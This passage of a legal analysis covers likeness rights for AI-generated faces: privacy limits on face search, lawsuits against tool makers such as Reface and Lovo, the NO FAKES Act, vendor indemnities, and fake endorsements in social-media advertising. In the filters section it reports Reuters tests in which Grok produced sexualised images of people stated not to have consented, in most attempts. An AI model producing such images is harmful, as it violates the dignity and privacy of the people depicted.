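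Face search would be the best way to find someone like Jana, but privacy law restricts it more than any of the other checks. Under the GDPR, processing facial measurements to identify someone generally requires that person's explicit consent or one of a few narrow exceptions, and none of them covers an advertiser trying to avoid a lawsuit. Even if the generated woman matches no real person, the search compares her with millions of people who never agreed to it. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined the face-search company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a database of such people's faces. Since February 2025 the AI Act has also banned using AI to build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the web. In Illinois, people whose faces a company scans without written consent can sue for $1,000 each if the company was careless and $5,000 if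 it acted intentionally or recklessly.

A lawful version of the search would cover fewer people. A model agency could ask its models to agree to have their faces compared with generated ones for this purpose, and brands could send the agency generated faces before publication. This would protect working models but not Jana, and brands may not like the agency learning that they use generated people.

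The rules on fault affect an advertiser's incentive to check whether a generated face resembles a real person's. In California, a brand that runs a check, finds Mira and publishes anyway has given her the proof she needs, whereas a brand that never looked can say it didn't know. A judge might treat a deliberate refusal to look as knowledge, but Mira would have to prove that it was deliberate. New York's rule gives the brand more reason to check, because it must pay compensation whether or not it knew, and it can save money by finding her before it publishes. The Beijing court's reasoning in Li's case directly penalises an advertiser for failing to check, at least where the person is prominent enough for the advertiser to see the risk.

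A brand could pay a booker from a model agency, who looks at faces all day, to check its generated pictures before publication. At one minute a picture, a catalogue of 500 would take a little over eight hours. A booker would not need facial measurements, and might well have noticed the neck tattoo in Life8's pictures.

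## When the maker of the image tool is liable

Mira's photographer made the raincoat picture with an image generator. The company that sells the generator probably has far more money than he does, but it never met Mira, didn't choose her and didn't publish the advertisement. Because it is harder to hold a company responsible for what a customer did, people who sue tool makers have mostly based their claims on the company's own actions, such as using them to attract customers, selling a copy of them, or training on their pictures.

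### Using a person to sell the app

The phone app Reface lets users put their own faces on celebrities in short clips. Its maker, NeoCortext, offers a free basic version that stamps "made with reface app" on every clip. Users can remove the stamp by subscribing, for $5.99 a week or $36.99 for life, according to Piracy Monitor's *Appeals Court upholds right to protect likeness against unpermitted use*. Kyland Young, a reality television contestant, sued NeoCortext in 2023 under California's section 3344, on behalf of himself and others whose clips were in the app. He argued that each stamped clip advertised the subscription.

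The user's face replaces Young's in the finished clip, which NeoCortext argued made it a new work. Judge Wesley Hsu refused to dismiss the case in September 2023, reasoning that only the face changes and that some results still show Young's body "in the setting in which he became a celebrity", as The Fashion Law reported.

NeoCortext appealed and lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Kyland Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024). Section 3344 covers only knowing use, and the company argued that Young had not shown that its use was knowing. The judges found his allegations sufficient, since he said the company had made its clips searchable by name and that his were among them. They also held that copyright law did not displace his claim, because he objected to the use of his likeness in advertising, not to the distribution of the clips. His case differs from that of Delacruz, the swimwear model who lost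 on the copyright point in July 2026, because the billboards she objected to advertised the swimwear she had posed for, while Young had never posed for Reface.

The last dispute concerned California's defence for transformative works, which protects someone who uses a celebrity's likeness as raw material for something new. The court held that a jury could reasonably reject that defence because the clips allegedly show Young in the roles he is known for.

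The ruling is not binding precedent, and the judges had only his allegations to consider. One of them, Roopali Desai, complained that appeals at such an early stage can stall cases for months or years. This appeal took 15 months, and no later ruling was found.

A general image generator has no list of clips under people's names, so Mira could not easily show that its maker knew about her. Meta's short-lived Muse Image feature was closer to Reface, because users picked a person by tagging an account and Meta supplied the photographs. A vendor also takes on more risk when it puts a recognisable person in its own promotional gallery, because that is ordinary advertising and the rules for advertisers apply.

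### Selling a copy of a person

In 2019 and 2020, voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage made recordings for clients they had found on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace. The clients told them the recordings were for internal and academic research. According to the actors' lawsuit, the clients worked for Lovo, a company that makes AI voices. Lovo allegedly trained its generator on the recordings and sold clones of the two voices as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

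In July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken of the federal court in Manhattan decided which claims could continue. His rulings in the table come from Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc*. The last column applies them to a model whose face a vendor has copied.

| Claim | Ruling | If the vendor copied a face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of contract | Continues, because the Fiverr messages limited the use | Same, if the model's messages or release set a limit |
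| New York's portrait and voice statute | Continues, because the clone is a recognisable representation of the person | Same, and easier, since the statute has covered pictures from the start |
| New York consumer protection law | Continues, because Lovo promised customers commercial rights that it lacked | Same |
| False association (Lanham Act) | Dismissed, because the voice was the product and not a sign of who stood behind it | Probably the same, unless the vendor uses the face to promote itself |
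| Copyright: playing Sage's own recording to investors and on YouTube | Continues | The photographer's claim, not the model's |
| Copyright: training | Dismissed for lack of detail, with permission to try again | The photographer's claim |
| Copyright: the clones | Dismissed, because copyright in a recording does not cover imitations of the voice | Less certain, because copyright in a photograph also covers adaptations; again the photographer's claim |

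The consumer protection claim could also matter to advertisers. Oetken accepted that Lovo's customers had received something worth less than promised, because using the clones commercially would break New York law. A brand that licenses a generated face with "full commercial rights" could make the same claim against its vendor if the woman whose face was copied comes forward.

The closest parallel to Lovo in fashion would be a vendor that offers retailers a catalogue of ready-made synthetic performers. If it had fine-tuned one performer, "Sophie", on photographs of a single woman, it would be selling a named copy of someone it knew about, much as Lovo allegedly did. It is much harder to argue that the vendor of a general image generator itself used a particular woman's likeness, because she appears reliably only if a user uploads her picture or the generator has memorised her.

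The actors filed a new complaint three weeks after the ruling, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, and Lovo again moved to dismiss. Lovo then filed for bankruptcy, and Oetken paused the case on 28 May 2026, before the hearing on that motion. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. If the actors won and the other creditors were paid in full, about $227,000 would remain, before bankruptcy costs, for everyone whose voice Lovo had cloned. That would be $227 each if there were 1,000 such people.

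### Training on someone's pictures

Three visual artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, brought the first well-known American lawsuit against makers of image generators in January 2023. The suit was mostly about copyright, but the artists also claimed that Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt had violated their rights of publicity. Users could type an artist's name and get pictures in her style, and the artists argued that this exploited their names. They made no claim about the use of their faces.

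Judge William Orrick dismissed the publicity claims that autumn, as Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt* (2023) reported. The complaint contained no facts showing that the companies had used these artists' names to advertise or sell their products, but he let the artists try again. His order on their next complaint, the Northern District of California's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), granted the companies' motions only in part. One of the surviving claims accused Midjourney of false endorsement over a published list of artists whose styles its generator could imitate. By October 2025 the two sides were exchanging evidence, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The U.S. copyright lawsuits against AI companies continue unabated* (2025).

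The artists' publicity claim failed when they could not point to any promotion, and a related claim survived once they could, which is consistent with *Young*. A human model whose pictures are merely in the training data has no promotion to point to.

Biometric privacy claims do not require that a face was used to promote something, and claims under the Illinois law on face scans have led to settlements. In February 2026 a judge approved a $6,022,500 settlement over two YouTube video-editing features that allegedly scanned users' faces, according to Mealey's *$6 Million Settlement Approved In YouTube Biometric Privacy Class Action* (2026). In July an appeals court in Chicago vacated another settlement, with the maker of a massive photo database, because class members from the rest of the country had lacked their own representative and lawyer, according to Mealey's Data Privacy Report's *AI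 Privacy Settlement Vacated, Remanded For Lack Of Separate Class Counsel* (2026).

Neither case involved training an image generator, and such training may not involve a scan at all. A generator that learns to remove noise from photographs does not calculate a face embedding for each person. Developers do calculate embeddings when they sort training pictures with face recognition software, as do tools that encode the face in an uploaded reference image. Jack Flora's lawsuit over the avatar app Lensa concerned this last kind of tool. He alleged that Lensa's maker, Prisma Labs, collected users' facial geometry without properly telling them. A judge sent the dispute to private arbitration in 2023, so it produced no public ruling on the question.

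A claim can also fail because of where the company acted. In 2022 a federal judge in Seattle rejected Illinois residents' claims against Microsoft and Amazon over a face recognition dataset built from Flickr photographs, because too little of the companies' conduct took place in Illinois.

European data protection law covers Jana's photographs whether or not anyone measures her face, but a company can sometimes process them without her consent if its legitimate interests outweigh hers. In May 2025, in urgent proceedings, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, partly because users could object. The EU's data protection authorities had concluded in December 2024 that a trained AI system can itself contain personal data if someone could extract it. Given the results of the memorisation experiments, it would be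 hard to show that anyone could extract the data of Jana, who isn't famous.

The Beijing Internet Court gave the people pictured more protection in its two judgments of 20 June 2024 on the face-swapping app. The plaintiffs lost on portrait rights but won on personal information. The app charged users for templates made from the plaintiffs' short videos, which were public but marked by their makers as not licensed to any paid software. The operator pointed out that another company had supplied the face-swapping technology. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the court held the operator responsible because it had decided how and how far to process the faces.

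Young and the Beijing plaintiffs had nearly the same complaint, that an app had kept their bodies in clips but replaced their faces. The Californian judges thought the clips might still be using Young because he was known for the scenes in them. The Beijing court also looked at what had gone into the app. That approach is better suited to people who model for a living, but it requires proof that the company handled a particular person's pictures. The Beijing plaintiffs had that proof, but a woman whose pictures are among billions in a secret dataset does not.

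### Answering for what users do

Suppose the vendor did nothing with Mira's pictures except accept the photographer's upload. Under settled American copyright law, the maker of such a tool may be liable for users' copying if the maker encouraged it or if the tool is good for little else. Courts have said much less about whether the same approach applies to the right of publicity.

One practical argument for liability is that the vendor earns money from each picture and can refuse a request before any harm is done, while the injured person may never find out who typed it. A vendor's strongest reply is that a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it consented. For both H&M's agreed replicas and the raincoat picture, the software receives photographs of a woman and an instruction to show her in other clothes. A vendor that had to be certain would need proof of consent for every face,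 including those in family pictures, so it might refuse them all.

That reply is persuasive for advertising, where replicas made with the person's consent are common. It is much weaker once Mira has written to the vendor, or when someone asks a tool to undress a stranger. In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, over sexualised pictures that users had made of her. Her lawyers argued that Grok was a badly designed product, which doesn't require showing that xAI singled her out.

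Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, makes companies liable for distributing software whose primary purpose is to produce a person's likeness or voice without authorisation. The Act might cover a face-swapping app that comes with celebrities' faces, but it almost certainly would not cover a general image generator.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act complicates American claims based on state law because it protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. A vendor can argue that the picture is the user's because the user provided the request and the photograph. The opposing argument is that the statute doesn't protect anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the content, and that the vendor's software generated the picture. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the section, have said that it was not meant for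 generative AI. The argument against protection looks stronger for a generated face, but no appeals court appears to have decided the point.

A vendor could lose section 230's protection anyway, because the statute does not limit intellectual property law. The Ninth Circuit held in 2007 that this exception covers only federal intellectual property law, which would leave vendors protected from California publicity claims. The Third Circuit held in 2021 that the exception also covers state publicity rights, so the outcome may depend on where Mira sues.

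### What the NO FAKES Act would change

The NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Senate, would settle several of these questions. The Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June 2026, although some senators feared it would chill speech, as Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported. On 30 September its sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz blocked it, though he had voted for it in committee. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he argued that it might apply to satire and the AI pictures that President Trump shares. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to start again.

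The version that left the committee, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, would give everyone a federal right to authorise realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance. A company that offers a tool would be liable if the tool meets any of these conditions:

- The company designed it primarily to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people.
- It has little commercial purpose or use apart from that.
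- The company, or someone working with it, promotes it for that purpose.

The company would also have to know this, or deliberately avoid knowing it. The bill would exempt every other tool maker from liability for the replicas its customers publish. OpenAI is among the bill's backers (Scherer, 2026, *NO FAKES Act clears US Senate Judiciary Committee on voice vote*), and this exemption may explain why. Reface would have trouble claiming the exemption, given Young's allegation about clips searchable by name. Muse Image would have been a harder case. Its feature for depicting tagged people, considered alone, seems to fit the first condition if those people have not agreed, but the feature was part of a chatbot with many other uses.

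A company that is not an online service would owe each injured person $25,000 for each such tool, or the person's actual loss plus the company's profits if that is more. If 1,000 celebrities in one app successfully sued, the company would owe at least $25 million. The bill would also remove the section 230 defence by treating the new right as intellectual property law. Online services would not have to search for replicas on their own initiative, except to remove further copies of some pictures that people have already reported.

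The bill is milder on advertisers than New York's statute. A brand would be liable only if it knew the replica was unauthorised or avoided finding out, and it would avoid liability if it removed the picture as soon as feasible after learning the truth. Life8, which withdrew its picture soon after the Taiwanese model Lin Guan-yi complained, might owe nothing under such a rule. The photographer who uploaded Mira's pictures could not use this defence because he knew from the start that she had not agreed. Labelling a picture as AI-generated would not protect anyone from liability.

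Under a separate rule for generated lookalikes, nobody would be liable for a "purely coincidental" resemblance if the real person lacks public recognition or has a likeness without commercial value. Jana would lose because she has neither public recognition nor a commercially valuable likeness. A catalogue model's face has commercial value, but she would also lose if she lacks public recognition. Melanie Kieback's claim might still succeed because she has a large following.

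State claims would mostly survive the bill. It would override state law only on replicas in expressive works, which probably don't include ordinary product advertising. It would also preserve state rules about replicas and tools that existed on 2 January 2025, as New York's and Tennessee's statutes did.

### Who pays under the vendor's terms

An advertiser that loses a lawsuit brought by a model may hope to recover the money from the image tool's vendor. Large vendors offer indemnities, mainly to business customers, but they drafted these with copyright in mind. The table summarises the terms four vendors had published by 2025. Vendors revise these terms often, so a brand has to read the version attached to its own contract.

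| Vendor | Whom it protects | Claims over a likeness | What the customer answers for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adobe Firefly, trained largely on licensed stock | Business customers on eligible plans, for eligible features | Covered: the terms name publicity and privacy rights | Uploaded material and later changes to the picture |
| OpenAI | Business customers and developers | Not named: the promise covers "intellectual property" claims | Rights in everything uploaded; output it should have known was infringing |
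| Google Cloud | Customers of listed services, for unaltered output | Not named: again intellectual property | Uploaded material; deliberate infringement |
| Midjourney | Nobody | No promise | The company's own losses, if the user knowingly infringed |

None of these promises would help with the raincoat picture, because the photographer uploaded Mira's photographs without her consent and vendors make customers responsible for what they upload. The promises are most useful to Jana's retailer, which typed a description and got a real woman's face, but only the wording in the first row clearly covers her claim. Under the second and third, the retailer would have to argue that a right in one's face is intellectual property. Vendors can respond by citing the Ninth Circuit's narrow reading of that phrase in section 230, although the court was interpreting a statute, not a contract.

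Terms of use also forbid misuse. Since October 2025, OpenAI's policy has barred using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Such a rule lets the vendor close a customer's account and helps it argue that it never encouraged the misuse. Mira normally cannot enforce the rule because she is not a party to the contract.

### Filters for real faces

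Vendors also build restrictions into the tools. Some refuse requests that name a celebrity, check uploads or finished pictures for famous faces, or keep a list of people who have objected. These restrictions vary by product. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 declined requests for public figures by name, but the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025 accepted many of them and let public figures opt out.

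Outside tests have found large differences in what vendors' tools refuse. In early 2026, after xAI had announced new limits on Grok, Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often stating that the person shown had not agreed. Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts and, a few days later, in 29 of 43. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests. The test is small and does not concern advertising, but it weakens any claim that a vendor cannot reasonably refuse such requests.

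In March 2025 Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products. Four, including Lovo's, had no meaningful check that the speaker had agreed, and typically let the customer continue after ticking a box. A similar box would have stopped Mira's photographer only if he was unwilling to lie, but ticking it would have meant stating in writing that he had her permission, which her lawyer could use later.

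Filters that block famous faces do not protect working models, because no vendor's software recognises them. A vendor could let models register their faces and have the generator refuse uploads that match. But the vendor would then have to measure the face in every upload, including those of people who never registered, and in Illinois it would need their written consent first.

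## Fake endorsements sold as advertisements on social platforms

Emily Schuman writes the lifestyle blog Cupcakes and Cashmere and has more than 500,000 Instagram followers. In 2026 an advertisement for Gala, a telehealth company she had never heard of, showed her holding up a vial of a GLP-1 drug, the class of weight-loss medicine that includes Ozempic. Arielle Pardes reported the case in the Guardian on 12 September, and SmarterArticles' *Deepfakes Did Not Steal Your Face* (2026) traces the picture to a selfie Schuman had taken in her car years earlier. Another advertisement showed her with darker hair, applying foundation for the cosmetics brand Meroda. On TikTok, generated images of her promoted the blood-testing company Superpower.

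Her followers noticed first and wrote to ask about the sponsorship, because promoting a weight-loss drug seemed out of character for her. She and her manager complained to Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and spent weeks chasing the company before the Gala advertisement came down. The Meroda advertisement was still running when the Guardian published its article.

If shoppers believe such a picture, it is nearly a standard case of false endorsement, and nobody needs a similarity score to tell whom it shows. Schuman's difficulty is finding out who made it. Gala's name on the advertisement suggests that Gala did, but companies often profit from advertisements that somebody else made and paid for.

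### Creators and doctors

The creator Michel Janse was on her honeymoon when followers told her that an ad showed her promoting erectile-dysfunction pills. "It was me, in my clothes, in my bedroom," she told Marketing Brew (*Deepfakes are spreading, putting creator and brand safety at risk*, 2024). The ad's makers had used a video from her YouTube channel. The podcaster Arielle Lorre accused Skaind of using an AI version of her and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, and it blocked her on social media. Meta refused her request to remove the ad, according to the Daily Dot.

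Doctors are attractive targets because viewers trust them about medicine and many have lectures online. David Amron (2026), a doctor at the Roxbury Institute, told the US Senate's aging committee in July that scammers had combined real footage from his YouTube channel with stolen media logos, AI-generated celebrities, and a generated likeness and voice of his colleague Karen Herbst. His patients raised the alarm.

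In *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements*, the British fact-checker Full Fact followed links from fake videos of academics and doctors to Wellness Nest, a US supplements company. The people imitated included Michael Mosley, a television doctor who had died. Wellness Nest told Full Fact that it had nothing to do with the videos and could not monitor affiliates around the world. Many of the videos were ordinary posts with a link on the account's home page, so TikTok was not necessarily paid to show them.

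### From the seller to the screen

An affiliate is an independent marketer who earns a commission on each sale that comes through their link. Suppose an affiliate earns 30% on a $60 supplement, or $18 a sale, and spends $400 to show an advertisement 40,000 times. If one viewer in 800 buys, the affiliate earns $900 from 50 sales, for a profit of $500. If adding a trusted doctor's face doubles sales, the profit rises to $1,400. The seller pays only for completed sales and doesn't need to see the advertisement.

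The affiliate may hire a contractor to make the video, perhaps someone working under a username on a freelance site. The affiliate or another contractor then uploads the video to an advertising account, enters a payment card and chooses an audience. The platform's software reviews the advertisement, and an auction determines who sees it.

| Link in the chain | What it contributes | What anyone usually checks |
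| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller | The product and the commission | Company details, if the platform or affiliate network asks for them |
| Affiliate | The idea, the link and the advertising budget | Where to send the commission |
| Contractor | The generated picture or video | Nothing beyond a freelance profile |
| Advertising account | The upload and the payment | The payment method; business documents in some countries and for some products |
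| Automated review | Approval | Signs of fraud and banned content |
| Auction | The audience | How likely viewers are to respond |

These checks don't normally include asking the person pictured. Even a strict identity check covers only the account holder, who may be a contractor with little money or someone whose account a fraudster has taken over. Snopes noted that the people behind a 2023 advertisement with a faked voice of the television doctor Jennifer Ashton were paying Meta with either their own funds or "improperly accessed" ones.

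Even when the advertiser is well known, its responsibility for fake endorsements can be unclear. Of the top 100 creators whose posts the shopping site Temu had paid to promote on Meta's platforms, 73 were probably fake accounts, according to research reported by Fortune (2026). The researchers could not tell whether Temu was doing this deliberately or had fallen for scammers. 404 Media reported that the supplement company Humann is suing a rival, Ambrosia Brands, alleging that it directed and influenced the creation of hundreds of TikTok Shop videos and advertisements with AI-generated "doctors". Those doctors appear to be invented, but evidence that the seller gave its affiliates instructions, payments or a folder of approved pictures would help Schuman as well as Humann.

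MediaWell's *Clickbait Cures* describes an investigation of 390 health products that affiliate programmes promoted on Facebook and Google across the EU with unfounded claims to cure conditions such as diabetes and psoriasis. Health authorities had flagged 20% of the products.

Meta's advertising auction can favour a fake endorsement over an honest advertisement. Meta ranks advertisements by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that a viewer will do what the advertiser wants, then adding a score for quality. Leaving quality aside, suppose two advertisers each bid $20 for a sale. Meta estimates that one viewer in 1,000 will buy after seeing the ordinary advertisement, and two in 1,000 after seeing the one with a fake endorsement from a doctor. The first advertisement is then ranked at 2 cents and the second at 4 cents, so the fake wins, and the honest advertiser would have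 to bid more than $40 to beat it.

### What Meta earns and what it catches

In November 2025 Reuters reported that internal Meta documents from late 2024 projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, some $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. In one document, Meta estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. The company banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged other suspected fraudsters more as a penalty. Users who clicked on a scam advertisement were likely to see more of them. According to another document, Meta barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking steps that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue.

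Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it included many legitimate advertisements, but he gave no corrected figure. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025.

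The projection included illegal gambling and banned medicines, so it doesn't measure fake endorsements. Meta's own figures don't either. A fall in reports may mean fewer scams or fewer users reporting them, and a count of removals is of little use without the number that got through.

Suppose Meta's software rates 1,000 advertisers 90% likely to be fraudulent. If the ratings are accurate, banning them all would remove 900 fraudsters and 100 honest businesses, some of which depend on the platform for customers. The 95% threshold leaves all 1,000 in place. Meta has good reason to avoid wrongful bans, but it could hold back advertisements until the advertisers had proved their identity. The penalty price is harder to defend. It makes fake advertisements lose more auctions, but Meta earns more from those that still win.

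Losses to deepfakes are also hard to count. SmarterArticles found that a widely repeated figure of $3.7 billion for 2026 covers January 2020 to June 2026 and counts only losses reported in the press. The US Federal Trade Commission has firmer figures, but they cover all scams that began on social media, whether or not they used a fake face. People reported losing $2.1 billion to such scams in 2025, eight times as much as in 2020.

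Meta's most relevant safeguard is face recognition, which it began testing in October 2024 and which now covers nearly 500,000 public figures, by its own count. When Meta's review software flags an advertisement as a possible scam using a celebrity, the system compares the face with the celebrity's profile pictures. Meta blocks the advertisement if the faces match and the advertisement is a scam. Meta described this system to the American programme TODAY after an advertisement for a medical cream used Oprah Winfrey's likeness, according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database. The advertisement was gone by then. The programme's weatherman, Al Roker, had also seen a fake version of himself recommend a cure for hypertension, a condition he doesn't have.

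Meta looks only at suspicious advertisements because checking every advertisement would falsely match too many people. With 500,000 enrolled faces and a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, an innocent person in an advertisement has a 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^500,000 = 39% chance of matching some celebrity. A stricter threshold would lower that chance but would also miss more altered faces, such as Schuman's with darker hair.

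Influencers pose another problem because they often appear in genuine advertisements. A match shows that Schuman is in the picture but not whether she agreed. Instagram already lets a creator approve a brand's use of her posts as advertisements, so Meta could require the same approval whenever an advertisement matches an enrolled face. Advertisers who had hired the creator through an agency would complain about the delay. The check would not protect people outside the register, who include most models and doctors.

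Automated review can also miss advertisements that a company has publicly promised to stop. In June 2025, Meta announced new technology to catch advertisements for "nudifiers", apps that undress people in photographs. Thousands more ran afterwards, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. Reporting an advertisement does not always work either. According to Erie News Now's *A TikTok Creator Had Their Face Stolen by AI*, TikTok kept replying that there was no violation when the creator Joan Flaherty reported an advertisement that used her face to sell a shop's product.

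### Section 230 when the platform is paid

Newspapers can be liable for advertisements they print, but American online platforms mostly are not liable for those they run, because courts apply section 230 to paid advertisements as well as to users' posts. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told American Banker that courts have widely applied the law this way since *Goddard v. Google* in 2009.

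Judge Richard Seeborg of the Northern District of California issued two rulings on 24 March 2026 that show where the protection may end. In the first, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), fraudsters had run Facebook and Instagram advertisements that used the name and photograph of John Suddeth, a Florida investment professional, along with made-up quotations from him. Viewers who responded were led to a WhatsApp group, where someone posing as Suddeth urged them to buy shares in a Chinese healthcare company. On 29 July 2025 the company lost about 90% of its value within minutes.

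Suddeth and other advisers argued that Meta had helped to develop the message by amplifying it. Seeborg dismissed the case because the advisers had stated in their own complaint that the scammers made and uploaded the advertisements, and because Meta's delivery tools were neutral about content. He also rejected their argument that the claims fell under section 230's exception for intellectual property, which the Ninth Circuit reads narrowly. Even the false endorsement claim did not qualify, although it comes from the same federal statute as trademark claims.

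The second ruling, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerned investors who had lost money in a similar scheme. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, Meta's tool for generating advertising text and pictures. Seeborg held that section 230 does not protect content that Meta itself generates, even if a scammer supplied the idea. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, quotes Seeborg's impatient reply to Meta's point that only software had reviewed the advertisement. Seeborg wrote that Meta had chosen to use software and could not now "claim it had no idea what was going on". Goldman thinks the judge dealt too quickly with the hard question of when a company knows what only its software has reviewed.

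On 11 June Seeborg still dismissed the investors' case, under a 1998 statute that bars state-law class actions over false statements in share sales. He reasoned that if Meta had helped to write the lies, the investors were really bringing a securities claim. In July another judge dismissed two similar cases for the same reason.

That obstacle would not affect someone like Schuman, since nobody was selling shares. If Meta's tool had generated her face, *Bouck* would be a good precedent for her. But the complaint has to allege facts about the tool, and usually only the advertiser and Meta know which tool made the picture. The question will come up more often. *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers* (Parisi, 2026) reports that Meta has begun generating AI versions of advertisements for its clients, which has annoyed some fashion brands. A brand could then publish a face that Meta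 generated without the brand asking for it.

*Forrest v. Meta*, whose 2024 ruling Seeborg relied on in *Bouck*, is the most advanced of these cases. Scammers had used the face of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, to sell fraudulent cryptocurrency investments. Judge Casey Pitts refused to dismiss Forrest's suit because Meta's tools might have affected what the advertisements looked like. The parties are now exchanging evidence, which could show publicly for the first time how much of a fake advertisement comes from the platform. Goldman regards both *Forrest* and *Bouck* as outliers and expects the Ninth Circuit to be sceptical.

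Seeborg let the Florida advisers try again, and they narrowed their case to impersonation in WhatsApp chats. *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta called that concession "fatal", arguing that section 230 would then cover the harm completely. According to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*, the judge found Meta's arguments "very compelling" at a hearing.

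A plaintiff can get past section 230 and still lose. Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, sued Meta over fake advertisements in which he seemed to endorse CBD, a cannabis product. A federal judge in Delaware rejected Meta's section 230 defence but dismissed the case because the Arkansas publicity law requires knowing use, as MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Huckabee Suit Against Meta Over Fake CBD Ads* reported. Schuman could more easily show that Meta knew, at least for the weeks after she reported the advertisement. However, Meta's terms require most users to sue in California, where section 230 would probably defeat her publicity claim before the question of knowledge arose.

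### What the terms of service promise

*Calise v. Meta* relies on a contract instead. Christopher Calise and Anastasia Groschen say they bought goods through Facebook advertisements from sellers who cheated them. According to Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*, they allege that Meta courted Chinese advertisers although it knew 30% of them broke its rules. In June 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that section 230 barred their other claims but not the claim that Meta had broken its own promises, because a company's duty to keep a promise is separate from its role as a publisher.

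Judges have disagreed about whether Meta's terms commit it to acting against harmful content. In September 2025 Judge Jeffrey White let contract claims proceed, partly because Meta states in its terms that it takes "appropriate" action against such content. He also called Meta's disclaimer of liability for other people's advertisements "unconscionable", according to MediaPost's *Meta Urges Appeals Court To Throw Out Suit Over Scam Ads*. In *Suddeth* and *Bouck*, Seeborg read the terms as rules for users and vague aspirations, with no promise to do anything specific. In another filing, quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026), Meta denied that its terms promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users.

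White allowed Meta to ask for an early appeal, which is now before the Ninth Circuit. Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026), filed by six consumer groups including Consumer Reports, supports the two users. The outcome matters to Schuman because her Instagram account gives her a contract with Meta. She would still have to prove what she lost because of the broken promise, and contract damages rarely cover distress.

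| Case | Who sued | Argument against Meta | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Forrest* | The person shown | Its tools shaped the advertisements | Section 230 defence failed at the first stage; parties exchanging evidence |
| *Suddeth* | The people shown | It amplified the advertisements | Dismissed in March 2026; the amended version is in doubt |
| *Bouck* | Deceived investors | Its AI tool generated part of the content | Section 230 defence failed; dismissed under securities law |
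| *Huckabee* | The person shown | It broke a state publicity law | Section 230 defence failed; dismissed because Meta did not know |
| *Calise* | Deceived shoppers | It broke its own terms | Contract claims alive, on appeal |

Early appeals like the one in *Calise* may become unusual. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeals in a case brought by California and other states. According to *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Nguyen, 2026), a platform that loses a section 230 argument at the start of a case has no automatic right to appeal immediately. A plaintiff who survives the first stage can therefore usually obtain internal documents before a higher court considers the question, which gives the platform a reason to settle.

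### Platform duties elsewhere

American federal law sets a removal deadline only for intimate images, which platforms have had to take down within 48 hours of a valid request since May 2026. Schuman was fully dressed in her car, so the deadline didn't help her.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform is not liable for an illegal advertisement it doesn't know about, but it loses this protection if it receives a sufficiently clear notice and fails to act promptly. Weeks of delay after a report like Schuman's would be hard to defend. Every advertisement must also show who placed it and who paid, and the largest platforms must keep a searchable archive of advertisements for a year after they last ran. Someone in Schuman's position could look up the payer there, though the entry is only as reliable as the details the advertiser supplied. Indicator found problems with how Meta implements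 these transparency rules. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, but the money goes to public budgets, not to the person depicted.

Data protection law may go further. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an anonymous advertisement on a Romanian site, owned by Russmedia, which falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and showed her photographs and telephone number. Although the site had removed it within an hour of her complaint, the court held the operator responsible for her data. Before publishing an advertisement containing sensitive personal data, the operator had to check that the advertiser was the person shown or had her explicit consent, and it could not rely on the legal protection for hosts. Health data is also sensitive, and the court treated false information as no less sensitive than true information. A picture of a woman holding a weight-loss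 drug arguably suggests something about her health. If courts extend the ruling that far, platforms in Europe will have to check for consent before publishing many fake medical endorsements. Platforms will object that no software can make that check for millions of advertisements a day. The rule would probably not cover a lipstick advertisement.

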